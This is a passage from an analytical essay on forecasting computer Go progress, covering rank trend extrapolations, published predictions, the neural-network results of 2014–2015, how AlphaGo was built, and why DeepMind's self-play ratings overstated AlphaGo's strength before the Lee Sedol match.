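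The target of 9 dan is also doubtful. By computer-go.info's conversion, Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, was at 6⅔ dan, barely above Zen's KGS rank. On the Elo scale that Silver and colleagues used for AlphaGo, he was 979 points above Crazy Stone, which had held 6 dan on KGS. At 230 points a dan, that would make him 10 dan. The same scale implies that he would beat Crazy Stone in nine games out of ten while giving it a four-stone handicap, yet two 9 dan professionals had lost to Crazy Stone at that handicap. European tournament ratings suggest a rank between these two estimates, with Fan Hui about two grades above Dickhut.

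An error in the target strength shifts the forecast date more when the trend line is shallow. Raising the target by one dan delays the date forecast from the 2009–2012 trend by nine months and the date forecast from the 2012–2015 trend by more than three years.

### The extrapolations people published

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. The Lee Sedol match came about a year after his predicted date. This is the most accurate known forecast of its kind, but it benefited from its timing, because Yamashita made it while programs were improving quickly and could not foresee the slowdown that followed. If he had extended the trend again in early 2015, he might have predicted a date two to nine years later than his first.

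Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, started from similar data but reached a much later date. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) rates Zen at 6 dan in fast games as of 2012, estimates that programs were improving by about one dan a year, and concludes that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Counted from 2012, that would be about 2022, which was six years too late.

Bostrom's rate was reasonable, so the error must be in the distance he assumed between Zen and the world champion. A decade of progress at one dan a year implies a gap of ten dan, but professionals of the highest grade were giving Zen only four stones. He could have reached ten by counting a full rank for each step from 6 dan to 7 dan amateur and then through the nine professional grades. If so, he treated the professional grades as three times as far apart as they are. With computer-go.info's target of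 9 dan, his figures give a date of 2015.

Katja Grace collected the available measurements of Go program strength for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Her report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Zen had gained close to one dan a year on KGS, and that the Ing prizes showed a little under one stone a year. The research group AI Impacts sums up her findings as about one stone a year for three decades. If Zen was at 5½ dan in March 2012, it would have reached 9 dan in the autumn of 2015 at that rate. The data for a good forecast were therefore published more than two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

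People who noticed the trend did not always expect it to continue. In the 2011 forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one member remarked that Zen had been 1 dan only two years earlier and called the progress stunning, but guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. At that pace, Zen would have gained another four dan by 2013. He was right to expect progress to slow, but he greatly overestimated how much it would.

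### "At least one decade faster than trend"

On 27 January 2016, the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of advanced AI, wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo represented "a break of at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". He took it as a sign that much more capable AI might arrive soon, and as evidence against the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve, even after a new insight.

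Yudkowsky credited the AlphaGo team with the observation about the trend. But the decade mentioned in their paper came from people's expectations, not from measurements.

The claim could still be true, and it can be checked. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. By this method, a jump in chess ratings in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress.

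The calculation depends on AlphaGo's lead over the best earlier program, Crazy Stone, which is easier to establish than Fan Hui's rank. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, AlphaGo on a single machine 2,890, and the distributed version that played Fan Hui 3,140. At 230 points a dan, AlphaGo's leads were 4.2 and 5.3 dan. Handicap games support the smaller figure. Single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77 percent of the games. Under DeepMind's handicap rules, those stones were worth three free moves, or about three dan, and winning 77 percent adds nearly one more, for a lead of about four dan.

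Adding 5.3 dan to Crazy Stone's 6 puts the distributed version of AlphaGo at a notional 11.3 dan in October 2015. The trend line through 2009–2012 would have reached that level about a year later, the line through all seven years almost five years later, the line through 2012–2014 about eight years later, and the line through 2012–2015 sixteen years later. Only the last of these fits Yudkowsky's "at least one decade".

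That line has the merit of using the latest data, but it treats a pause in progress as the trend. At Grace's long-run rate of one dan a year, a program that was 6 dan in March 2012 would have been between 9 and 10 dan by October 2015, which puts AlphaGo less than two years ahead. Most of AlphaGo's jump made up for the progress missed since 2012.

A ten-year jump would also have been rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly exceeded a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five worth between ten and a hundred years.

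Yudkowsky later made a different argument, which does not depend on the decade. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology but "broke trends on Go performance". He argues that small technical steps can produce large gains in ability. This claim is stronger because public programs had barely improved for more than three years, and AlphaGo was then four or five dan better than any of them.

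The same page raises the question of whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind. The AlphaGo paper gives a partial answer, because Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program with parts removed. With neither a policy network nor a value network, AlphaGo was rated 1,457. The policy network alone, choosing moves without any search, was rated 1,517. A version with playouts guided by the policy network was rated 2,416, and the full program was rated 2,890. These versions fill much of the gap that outsiders saw as a single leap. But the team made them for comparison, so they do not show how quickly the program improved during development.

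### Adjusting for hardware, people and data

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as before. Miles Brundage, the researcher who had asked Michael Bowling for a forecast in 2015, argued in early 2016 that this assumption did not hold for AlphaGo. DeepMind had devoted far more resources to its program than anyone had to the earlier ones, so he thought it misleading to place them all on one curve. He suggested keeping at least two records, one for small teams with modest computers and one for large teams with enormous ones. AlphaGo would then be the first entry in the second record, so it could not be a departure from the trend in the first.

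His main evidence was the effect of hardware on AlphaGo's rating. The paper reports these results for games at two seconds a move:

| Graphics processors (GPUs) | Ordinary processors (CPUs) | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 47 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 142 |
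| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 61 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 28 |

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, from strong amateur to professional level. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline difference. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points, or one dan, above Crazy Stone.

But the table can also be used as evidence against him. More than half of the total gain came from adding the second GPU, and two GPUs are not a massive cluster. With two, AlphaGo was already 809 points, or 3.5 dan, ahead of Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs. Going from eight GPUs to 280 added just 278 points. Single-machine AlphaGo by itself was right on the 2009–2012 trend line, three years ahead of the line through all seven years, and twelve years ahead of the 2012–2015 line.

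The older programs could not have closed the gap with AlphaGo by adding processors, either. Grace found that doubling the computing power gave a Go program about 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. The distributed AlphaGo had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, or a little over five doublings, which would be worth some 500 of the 1,211 points between them. Closing the whole gap at 100 points a doubling would have taken about 4,000 times the computing power. Earlier matches also showed that a program with far fewer processors could win with a smaller handicap. MoGo used 3,200 processor cores when it beat Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap in 2008. Four months later, Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba with seven stones on an eight-core PC.

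The best test is AlphaGo without its networks. That version was rated 1,457 Elo, below Crazy Stone, even though it ran on more CPUs. Adding the networks raised the rating by more than 1,400 points on the same machine, far more than the large cluster added. But the networks were useful only because GPUs could run them fast enough, and training them took 50 GPUs for about a month. The gains from the algorithm and the hardware can't be counted separately, because each depended on the other.

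Brundage thought that the same algorithms probably could not have produced a superhuman program ten or twenty years earlier, and that such a project might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one step if it had started ten or twenty years later, on faster machines. On this view, the project first became worth trying around 2015, and a forecaster who followed the price of computing could have noticed that.

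Brundage also pointed to DeepMind's team, which was much larger than those behind earlier Go programs, and to its data, which included 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong KGS players. He wrote that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo's strength depended on these games until DeepMind trained a program without them. AlphaGo Zero was later trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, so the games were not essential, though they may have made the first success come sooner.

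Nobody has measured what a larger team is worth in Elo points, so this part of the adjustment remains a matter of judgment. Zen's results in 2016 help somewhat. After four years at a four-stone handicap, Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi, a 9 dan professional, at three stones in March and Cho Hye-yeon, also 9 dan, at two in July. Later that year, running on a machine with four GPUs, it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun. A much smaller effort had thus closed most of the remaining gap in a year. But Zen had a value network by then, and DeepMind's paper had already explained how to build one. Zen's progress shows that a giant cluster was unnecessary once the method was known, but not how long a small team would have taken to find the method.

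Brundage's adjustment shows why a forecaster should have allowed for a result above the trend, but it does not give a corrected date. Outsiders in 2015 would have struggled to work one out because they could not see how much DeepMind was investing.

### How long programs took to cross the human range

Brundage also concluded from the hardware results that if a few extra processors can take a program from amateur to professional strength, human players may occupy only a narrow band of possible skill levels. A program might pass through that band so quickly that forecasters have little warning.

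Whether programs passed through the band quickly depends on where it begins. Grace later estimated for AI Impacts that programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, from a beginner to the best player in the world. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017.

Both ends of this period are approximate. The early date depends on informed guesses by David Fotland and a Go wiki, and Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Grace infers the later date from the Ke Jie match and from AlphaGo Zero's 89 percent score against the version that played in it. If that version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half. Ending the period at the Lee Sedol match instead would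 shorten it by a year, which is a small change relative to its length.

Going from 30 kyu to 9 dan in 30 years means gaining 38 ranks, or a little over one a year, which is close to the rate Grace had found in the separate series. Programs moved through the professional ranks much faster, with only 19 months between AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Ke Jie. By computer-go.info's conversion, the nine professional grades span only 2⅔ stones, so even at the old rate of one stone a year, programs would have gone from the level of the weakest professionals to that of the strongest in less than three years.

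## Reading the neural-network Go results of 2014 and 2015

Ranks and ratings measure how well existing programs play, so they don't show when a better method is coming, though research papers sometimes do. Several neural-network results in Go became public between December 2014 and January 2016, and a forecaster who read them had better reasons to expect a jump in playing strength than one who only extended the trend in ratings.

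### The belief that programs could not evaluate positions

In July 2014 Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the best solution they had found was to "skip the evaluation process entirely" and rely on random playouts. They expected further progress from adding a little knowledge to the playouts, such as common patterns of stones in a 3-by-3 area. They also wrote that giving a program only the rules of an unfamiliar game and having it try to learn by playing against itself had not proved effective.

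*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that many researchers held a stronger form of this belief. They had concluded that no program could represent or learn an evaluation function for Go. One reason was the number of positions, about 10^170. The other was that a single stone can save or kill a large group, so two boards that look almost identical can have different winners. Both this paper and the AlphaGo paper cite a 2002 survey by Müller for this belief. A 2002 survey is thin evidence of what most researchers thought in 2014, though Müller's *Spectrum* article suggests that he, at least, still saw no practical way to build such a function.

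Earlier experiments supported the pessimists. The self-taught program NeuroGo reached only about 13 kyu on the full board. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a network to predict experts' moves, and it was right 34.6 percent of the time but could not play at any reasonable level. But these networks were small, and Sutskever and Nair's had only one hidden layer. By 2014 much deeper networks had cut the error rate on a standard image-recognition test from 15.3 percent to 7 percent in two years. They were convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Go* (2018), Sutskever and Nair had already pointed out that this suits Go, because a good move usually stays good if the whole position shifts sideways. Two teams therefore had reason to repeat the old experiments with larger networks, and they did so independently.

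### December 2014: networks that played without search

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network at the University of Edinburgh to predict where an expert would play next. It was right 41 percent of the time on professional games and 44 percent on games from the KGS server. Training took about four days on one graphics card.

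The network then played whole games by choosing the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead. The version trained on KGS games won 86 percent of its games against GNU Go, a program whose methods predated Monte Carlo tree search, and 12 percent against the much stronger Fuego. Clark and Storkey estimated its strength at 4 to 5 kyu, nine or ten ranks below Zen.

That rank was far below the best human players, but other findings in the paper pointed to rapid improvement. Accuracy rose in almost every case when Clark and Storkey made the network larger, and they stopped enlarging it mainly because training took too long. They called adding the network to a tree-search program the most obvious next step and thought the result could surpass every existing program. On 15 December, MIT Technology Review's headline was that neural networks looked "set to thrash the best human Go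 players". It gave no date, but it appeared only seven months after Wired published Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years".

Maddison and colleagues published their results the same month. Three of the four worked at Google: David Silver and Aja Huang at DeepMind, and Sutskever at Google Brain. They used 50 graphics processors and 29.4 million positions, and their twelve-layer network predicted 55 percent of expert moves. Huang, a 6 dan amateur, predicted about 52 percent on a sample of the same positions. Without search, the network beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games and won almost half its games against Pachi when Pachi used 10,000 playouts a move. With 100,000 playouts a move, Pachi won 89 percent of games.

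The most useful part of the paper for a forecaster was a comparison of networks of different sizes. The last column of the table converts each win rate into an Elo difference.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Elo relative to GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | +84 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | +293 |
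| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | +501 |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | +616 |

Going from three layers to twelve added over 500 rating points, or more than two dan. The ratings are rough because they come from lopsided scores against one weak opponent, but the larger network was clearly stronger. It also did nearly as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, which suggested that an even larger one would be better.

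A network that predicts moves better does not always play better, though. One of Clark and Storkey's smaller networks predicted only 36.8 percent of moves but won about 70 percent of its games against GNU Go, while the smallest network in the table predicted slightly more and won almost none. Clark and Storkey hid the previous moves from their networks because they feared that a network would otherwise learn to play near the last stone instead of judging the position. The comparison fits their view, although the two teams trained on different games.

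Maddison and colleagues also made a first attempt at combining their network with Monte Carlo tree search. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87 percent of games. They published no results for it against Zen or Crazy Stone, so outsiders could not tell how it compared with those programs. They predicted that this line of research would lead to "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible", but again gave no date.

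The December papers should have shortened a careful observer's forecast considerably. They showed that networks could choose good moves and that bigger networks chose better ones. They also showed that a Google company with plenty of hardware was openly trying to build a strong Go program, and game-AI specialists had said that faster progress depended on such an effort. Coulom had made his guess nine months before any of this was public, and Bowling gave his limit of five years soon after it became public.

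Networks that predicted expert moves solved only half of the evaluation problem, because programs still needed playouts to estimate who was winning.

### Darkforest, and Zen's neural version

Yuandong Tian of Facebook put a program called darkforest on KGS on 31 August 2015, and it played about 2,000 games there over the next five months. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes darkforest and two successors, darkfores1 and darkfores2. The successors learned to predict the next three moves instead of one, which made them play better but hardly improved the accuracy of their predictions.

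All three programs could play without search, so they can be compared with DeepMind's networks. The table gives their results against Pachi running 100,000 playouts a move.

| Made public | Network | Wins against Pachi | Elo relative to Pachi |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Maddison and colleagues | 11% | −363 |
| August 2015 | darkforest | 27% | −170 |
| November 2015 | darkfores1 | 59% | +63 |
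| Winter 2015–16 | darkfores2 | 73% | +169 |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo's policy network after self-play | 85% | +301 |

The teams used slightly different versions and settings of Pachi, so the differences are approximate. Even so, the public networks gained about 500 points in little more than a year, while the best programs on KGS had not gained a rank since 2012. A forecaster who followed only the leading programs would have missed this improvement. Much of the gain probably came from making the networks larger, because when Tian and Zhu built a smaller network with about as many weights as DeepMind's, it played about as well as DeepMind's.

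Without search, darkfores2 held a 3 dan rank on KGS. Tian and Zhu then combined it with Monte Carlo tree search on 44 graphics processors, and the resulting program, darkfmcts3, reached 5 dan. In less than a year of public play, it had caught up with Zen and Crazy Stone but not passed them. It also won one game and lost one against a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it four stones, the same handicap that professionals had been giving programs since 2012. An observer could reasonably have concluded either that neural networks were about to overtake the old programs or that they had stalled at the same level.

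Darkforest had no value network. Tian said so in an interview, according to a post in the forum thread *Deep Zen Go* (2016) that summarises a bad translation of it. He also called darkforest a one-man project that had started from scratch the year before, whereas some of the Google team had ten years' experience with Go programs. In the February 2016 revision of their paper, Tian and Zhu suggest training a second network to evaluate positions, but DeepMind had already published one.

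The last public test before DeepMind's announcement was a KGS tournament on 10 January 2016. Zen won, DolBaram came second and darkfmcts3 third (*Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, 2016). Darkfmcts3 was winning its game against Zen but ran out of time. At least two other entrants, Aya and HiraBot, also used neural networks, so the method had spread beyond Google and Facebook.

Zen reached 7 dan on 28 January, a day after DeepMind's paper appeared and so too late to warn anyone. The version that reached this rank was experimental and reportedly had neural networks added, and Zen's programmers had no time to copy anything from the paper. This suggests that the leading programs would have started improving again without AlphaGo.

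### How DeepMind built AlphaGo Fan

The program that beat Fan Hui combined a network much like those already public with a new one. Silver and colleagues trained the program in three stages.

They began with a policy network that learned to predict human moves, using the same KGS games as the 2014 paper. For each position s and the move a that the human chose, training adjusts the weights σ in the direction that makes the move more probable:

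Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

Training took about three weeks. The 57 percent accuracy given in the paper comes from a larger network that averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. That network was too slow to be useful in a search, and when it replaced the match network inside AlphaGo, the program won only 5 percent of games against the normal version. The network that AlphaGo used in matches scored 55.4 percent, almost exactly the accuracy Maddison and colleagues had published a year earlier.

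In the second stage, a copy of this network improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training used the same formula, multiplied by the result of the game, z:

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ denotes the copy's weights. After a win, z is +1, so every move the network made becomes more probable, and after a loss, z is −1, so every move it made becomes less probable. Bad moves in won games get rewarded too, but over many games these errors tend to cancel. After one day of training, or 1.28 million games, the network beat the original more than 80 percent of the time.

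The third stage produced the value network. The team first tried training it on the human games, but the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

The solution was to generate 30 million new games and take only one position from each. The policy network trained on human games played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. Each training example paired the position just after the random move with the game's final result. The value network trained on these examples had an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so it was no longer memorising. This stage depended on the previous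 one, because only a network that could play well without search could finish 30 million games quickly and sensibly.

The search then joined the parts. AlphaGo weighted the value network's estimate v of a position against the result z of a quick playout:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

DeepMind set λ to 0.5. If the value network gave +0.4 and the playout ended in a loss, V was −0.3. The program recorded V, instead of a plain win or loss, for every move on the way down the tree.

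The team used the original policy network to decide which moves the search should try first, although the self-play version was stronger on its own. They thought the original worked better in the search because humans consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the stronger network to concentrate on one. The stronger network was still the better choice for producing the value network's training games.

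### What the new part added

DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed show how much of its strength an outsider could have anticipated. The version with the policy network and playouts but no value network used essentially the design both December 2014 papers had recommended, and it was 487 points above Crazy Stone. Adding the value network added another 474 points. So public ideas account for about half of single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, though the split depends on the order in which the parts are added. But darkforest had gained much less from a similar design.

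Without its value network, AlphaGo would have been expected to score only about 6 percent against Fan Hui. So a forecaster who fully understood the 2014 papers and knew how well DeepMind would carry out the idea could have predicted a program about two dan stronger than any other, but not one that could beat a professional. Beating a professional took the value network, and the distributed version's extra hardware also helped.

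In the tests, a version that used both networks but no playouts was rated 2,177, higher than Crazy Stone, Zen or any other earlier program. It relied completely on a learned evaluation function of the kind that researchers had thought impossible, so its rating directly refuted that belief. The full program was better still, because the value network and the playouts made different mistakes.

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, at five seconds a move. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 86 percent of games against Zen and 99 percent against Pachi.

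### The match with Fan Hui

Fan Hui played ten games against the distributed version of AlphaGo at DeepMind's London office, one formal and one informal on each of five days. In the formal games each side had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. The informal games used only the 30-second periods. Fan Hui chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

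AlphaGo's eight wins in ten games are a better guide to its strength than its 5–0 result in the formal games. DeepMind used all ten games for its ratings, which put AlphaGo 232 points ahead of Fan Hui, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of 79 percent. Both of AlphaGo's losses came in the faster, informal games, but this is weak evidence that it was better at slow games. If the two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22 percent of the time.

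The referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, thought Fan Hui could have won some of the games. Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes how AlphaGo gave away a large corner in the third game, before Fan Hui lost his advantage with an overambitious move. Fan Hui was so upset that he went for a walk to calm down. He thought he would do better with more time, since AlphaGo moved quickly and left him less time to think during its turns.

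### The months of secrecy

Manning had agreed to keep the week free before anyone would tell him why, and DeepMind explained the event only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The result stayed secret for 110 days after the last game. During that time *Nature* reviewed the paper, and it accepted it on 5 January.

Outsiders did not know that a professional had lost to a program, so they carried on working and forecasting as before. When Tian and Zhu published their paper in November, they had never heard of AlphaGo, which was already the strongest Go program in the world. In a later revision, they rank darkforest with the best programs "except for AlphaGo".

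Hassabis told a news conference on 26 January that many researchers had expected a win over a top player to take another five or ten years, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*. In a blog post the next day, Silver and Hassabis gave only the ten-year figure.

Even specialists had not foreseen every part of AlphaGo. When Huang announced it on the computer Go mailing list, one of Zen's developers replied that training a value network was an interesting idea. Researchers in other parts of AI also seem to have missed the earlier signs. In reactions collected on 28 January in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Francesca Rossi of IBM said that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Bart Selman, another AI researcher, called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. But Maddison and colleagues had published a simple hybrid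 thirteen months earlier, and darkfmcts3, another hybrid, had come third in a tournament on 10 January.

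## Checking DeepMind's estimates of AlphaGo's strength before the Lee Sedol match

When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result in January 2016, the newest public evidence of AlphaGo's strength was more than three months old. The distributed version that played Fan Hui had a rating of 3,140. A comment quoted on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gives Lee Sedol's rating on the same scale as 3,515, fifth in the world. AlphaGo had to gain 375 points in the five months between the two matches to have an even chance against him. DeepMind's developers knew far more than anyone else about how much it had improved, but most of their evidence came from AlphaGo's games against itself.

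Silver has since explained that DeepMind timed the match by looking at how quickly AlphaGo was improving and estimating when it would pass the world champion. The challenge to Lee therefore relied on a trend forecast based on measurements that nobody outside the company could see.

An earlier test had persuaded Silver to expand the project. He told Communications of the ACM (*Playing With, and Against, Computers*) that if a network could reach amateur dan level just by looking at a position and picking a move, it was "time to hit the accelerate button". A network of this kind then beat a dan-level player who had joined the team. Silver says he regarded world-champion strength as inevitable from then on, but he said this years after AlphaGo had reached it.

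### What DeepMind could measure

The core team had about twelve people at its largest. According to *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025), they tried changes to the networks and kept the scores on an internal leaderboard. The basic test was a set of games between a new version and an old one. At five seconds a move, a game took about 20 minutes, and about 50 could run at once, so the team could find out within hours whether a change had helped.

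Games between versions of AlphaGo show which is stronger, but not how either would do against a person. To judge that, DeepMind had the ten games against Fan Hui, which showed how strong AlphaGo was in October. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, called these games "an anchor" in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said the team went to Seoul without knowing how strong the program had become against a human of Lee's standard.

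In a second kind of test, DeepMind had the new version give the old one a handicap. The *Nature* paper described version 13, and version 18 played Lee. Version 18 had better policy and value networks and a better search, and it ran on TPUs, Google's new chips for neural networks, instead of graphics processors. It won more than half its games against version 13 even when it gave three or four stones. That is a big improvement in less than half a year, but the test still compared AlphaGo only with itself.

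Fan Hui returned to DeepMind as an adviser and played the new versions morning and afternoon, looking for weaknesses. Shortly before the match, he told a reporter that Lee would face a much stronger machine than the one that had beaten Fan. There is no published score from these games, so they can't be used to calculate a rating.

The team also held a formal rehearsal. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, a team member says AlphaGo won one game and lost one in an "evaluation match" the week before. He says the loss would have made DeepMind look "extremely foolish" in public. He doesn't name the opponent, and two games are too few for a rating, but the result gave the team a reason to doubt its leaderboard.

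### Tuning AlphaGo against itself

Some of the improvement came from adjusting the search instead of the networks. AlphaGo's search had many settings, such as how strongly it favored moves it had hardly tried, how much weight it gave to playouts relative to the value network, and how long it thought about each move. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team chose these settings.

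At first they changed one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for every value they tried. Each value took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. This method also misses settings that only work well in combination. They switched to Bayesian optimization, which works as follows:

1. A statistical model uses the games played so far to predict the win rate for any combination of settings, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
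2. The program picks the combination with the largest expected improvement, E[max(f − f*, 0)], where f is the uncertain win rate of that combination and f* is the best win rate found so far.
3. AlphaGo plays 50 games with those settings against a fixed version of itself, and the result goes back into the model.

A combination can score well in the second step because the model predicts a high win rate for it or because the prediction is uncertain. When the search ends, the team takes the settings with the highest predicted win rate. Fifty games give a noisy estimate of the win rate, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, for two equal players. The model reduces this noise by combining results from similar settings.

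In two rounds of tuning before the match, the tuned version beat the untuned one in 63.2 and 64.4 percent of games, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. The team also tuned a formula for dividing up the thinking time under the conditions agreed with Lee. With this formula, AlphaGo won 66.5 percent of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move, which is worth another 119 points. (The paper's abstract credits the 66.5 percent to tuning the agent as a whole.)

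These three gains add up to 316 points, close to the 375 that separated the October version from Lee. That total excludes any gains from the new chips and the retrained networks. The networks were also learning from better games, because the team generated training games with very fast versions of AlphaGo, and tuning made four of those versions 129 to 300 points stronger. So the team had good reason to think that AlphaGo had improved a lot. But Chen and colleagues measured all these gains in games between versions of AlphaGo, and a 100-point gain in such games may not be worth 100 points against Lee.

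### The chart that put AlphaGo near 4,500

In late March 2016, after the match, members of the Go forum Life in 19x19 discussed a student's photograph of a slide from a lecture by Silver. The slide charted Go programs on the scale used in the *Nature* paper. It showed version 13 a little above 3,000, as expected, and version 18 near 4,500, almost 1,000 points above Lee.

Players in the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* were sceptical. Robert Jasiek pointed out that a program much stronger than the top professionals would not have lost a game to Lee. A British 4 dan who posts as Uberdude worked out that even a program rated 4,000 should have a 95 percent chance of winning a single game against Lee and a 78 percent chance of winning all five. He didn't think AlphaGo looked like a 4,000 player, "let alone 4500". But he added that it had lost its one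 game because of a single move far below its usual standard, so such a high rating might be plausible if DeepMind could fix that weakness.

A warning on the slide read "CAUTION: ratings based on self-play results", though the speaker's head hid part of it in the photograph.

The handicap result on the same slide provides a check on version 18's rating of 4,500. On the chart, version 18 is about 1,360 points above version 13, or almost six dan at 230 points per dan. But version 18 was only a little better than even when it gave version 13 three or four stones. If DeepMind kept the komi, as it did in the *Nature* tests, those stones were worth two or three free moves. If it used the ordinary rules, they were worth two and a half to three and a half. At one dan per move, version 18 would be about 460 to 800 points above version 13, with a rating of roughly 3,600 to 3,950.

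The conversion is rough. A stone may be worth more than 230 points between very strong players, who waste less of the advantage. Uberdude also doubted that programs of the time handled handicap games properly, and said he would rather know whether AlphaGo could give Fan Hui four stones. Even so, anyone who had both the handicap result and the 4,500 rating had a reason to distrust the rating, because each free move would have to be worth at least 390 points to reconcile the two.

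### Why games between versions overstate progress

Two versions of AlphaGo have similar networks, trained in similar ways, so they tend to misjudge the same positions. If both evaluate a dead group of stones as alive, neither takes advantage and the mistake loses no games, but it can lose the game at once against an opponent who recognizes that the group is dead. Self-play ratings therefore leave out most of the effect that shared weaknesses have against other opponents.

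They also magnify the remaining differences. When two programs judge positions in almost the same way, the one that searches slightly further wins most of the games. A slightly deeper search may matter less against a human professional, who has different strengths. Tuning adds to the problem because it selects the settings that do best against one fixed opponent. A rating of 4,500 is also the sum of many steps from one version to the next, so if every step is a little too large, the errors accumulate.

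A Go programmer who posts as pasky warned in the thread that results from self-play are "always massively exaggerated". He said that a new version might beat its predecessor in 75 percent of games but an unrelated program in only 52 percent. A gain of 191 Elo points would shrink to 14. He expected the effect to be weaker in very strong programs, but said nobody knew.

Aja Huang, who had led the programming of AlphaGo, agreed that people should be cautious about self-play results, but he cited two programs that had improved about as much against people as against their old versions. After Crazy Stone and Zen each added a policy network, they won at least 80 percent of games against their old versions, a gain of about 240 rating points, or one dan. Both also rose by one dan against people on KGS. The amount of inflation therefore varies a great deal between programs, and a developer can't correct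 for it by subtracting a standard amount.

### What each rating predicted

DeepMind later published a much lower rating for the program that beat Lee. The chart that Google DeepMind (2017) released with AlphaGo Zero shows it at about 3,700, and the AlphaGo Zero paper gives 3,739. The table shows what each rating, including Uberdude's example of 4,000, implies for a five-game match against a player rated 3,515, assuming the games are independent.

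| AlphaGo's rating | Source | Chance of winning a game | Expected wins in five | Chance of a 4–1 win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,140 | Version that beat Fan Hui | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 3,739 | Published in 2017 | 78% | 3.9 | 41% |
| 4,000 | Forum example | 94% | 4.7 | 23% |
| 4,500 | Self-play chart | 99.7% | 5.0 | 1.7% |

For the 3,739 row, the difference of 224 points gives AlphaGo a 1/(1 + 10^(−0.56)), or 0.78, chance of winning each game. That makes 3.9 expected wins in five games, very close to the four it won. Ratings of 3,140 and 4,500 fit the result badly. At 3,140, AlphaGo would have had less than a 1 percent chance of winning the match, and at 4,500, it would have had less than a 2 percent chance of losing even one game.

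But that fit is not independent evidence, because Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee when they calculated the ratings. They explain in the AlphaGo Zero paper that self-play alone made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. A player who scores four out of five against an opponent rated 3,515 has a performance rating of about 3,756, which is 17 points above the published 3,739. The published rating is a reasonable estimate made after the match, but it can't show that DeepMind could have predicted the score beforehand. The 2017 figures do give an idea of how inflated the earlier ratings were, since they put the gain between the Fan Hui version and the Lee version at about 600 points, less than half the gain on the 2016 chart.

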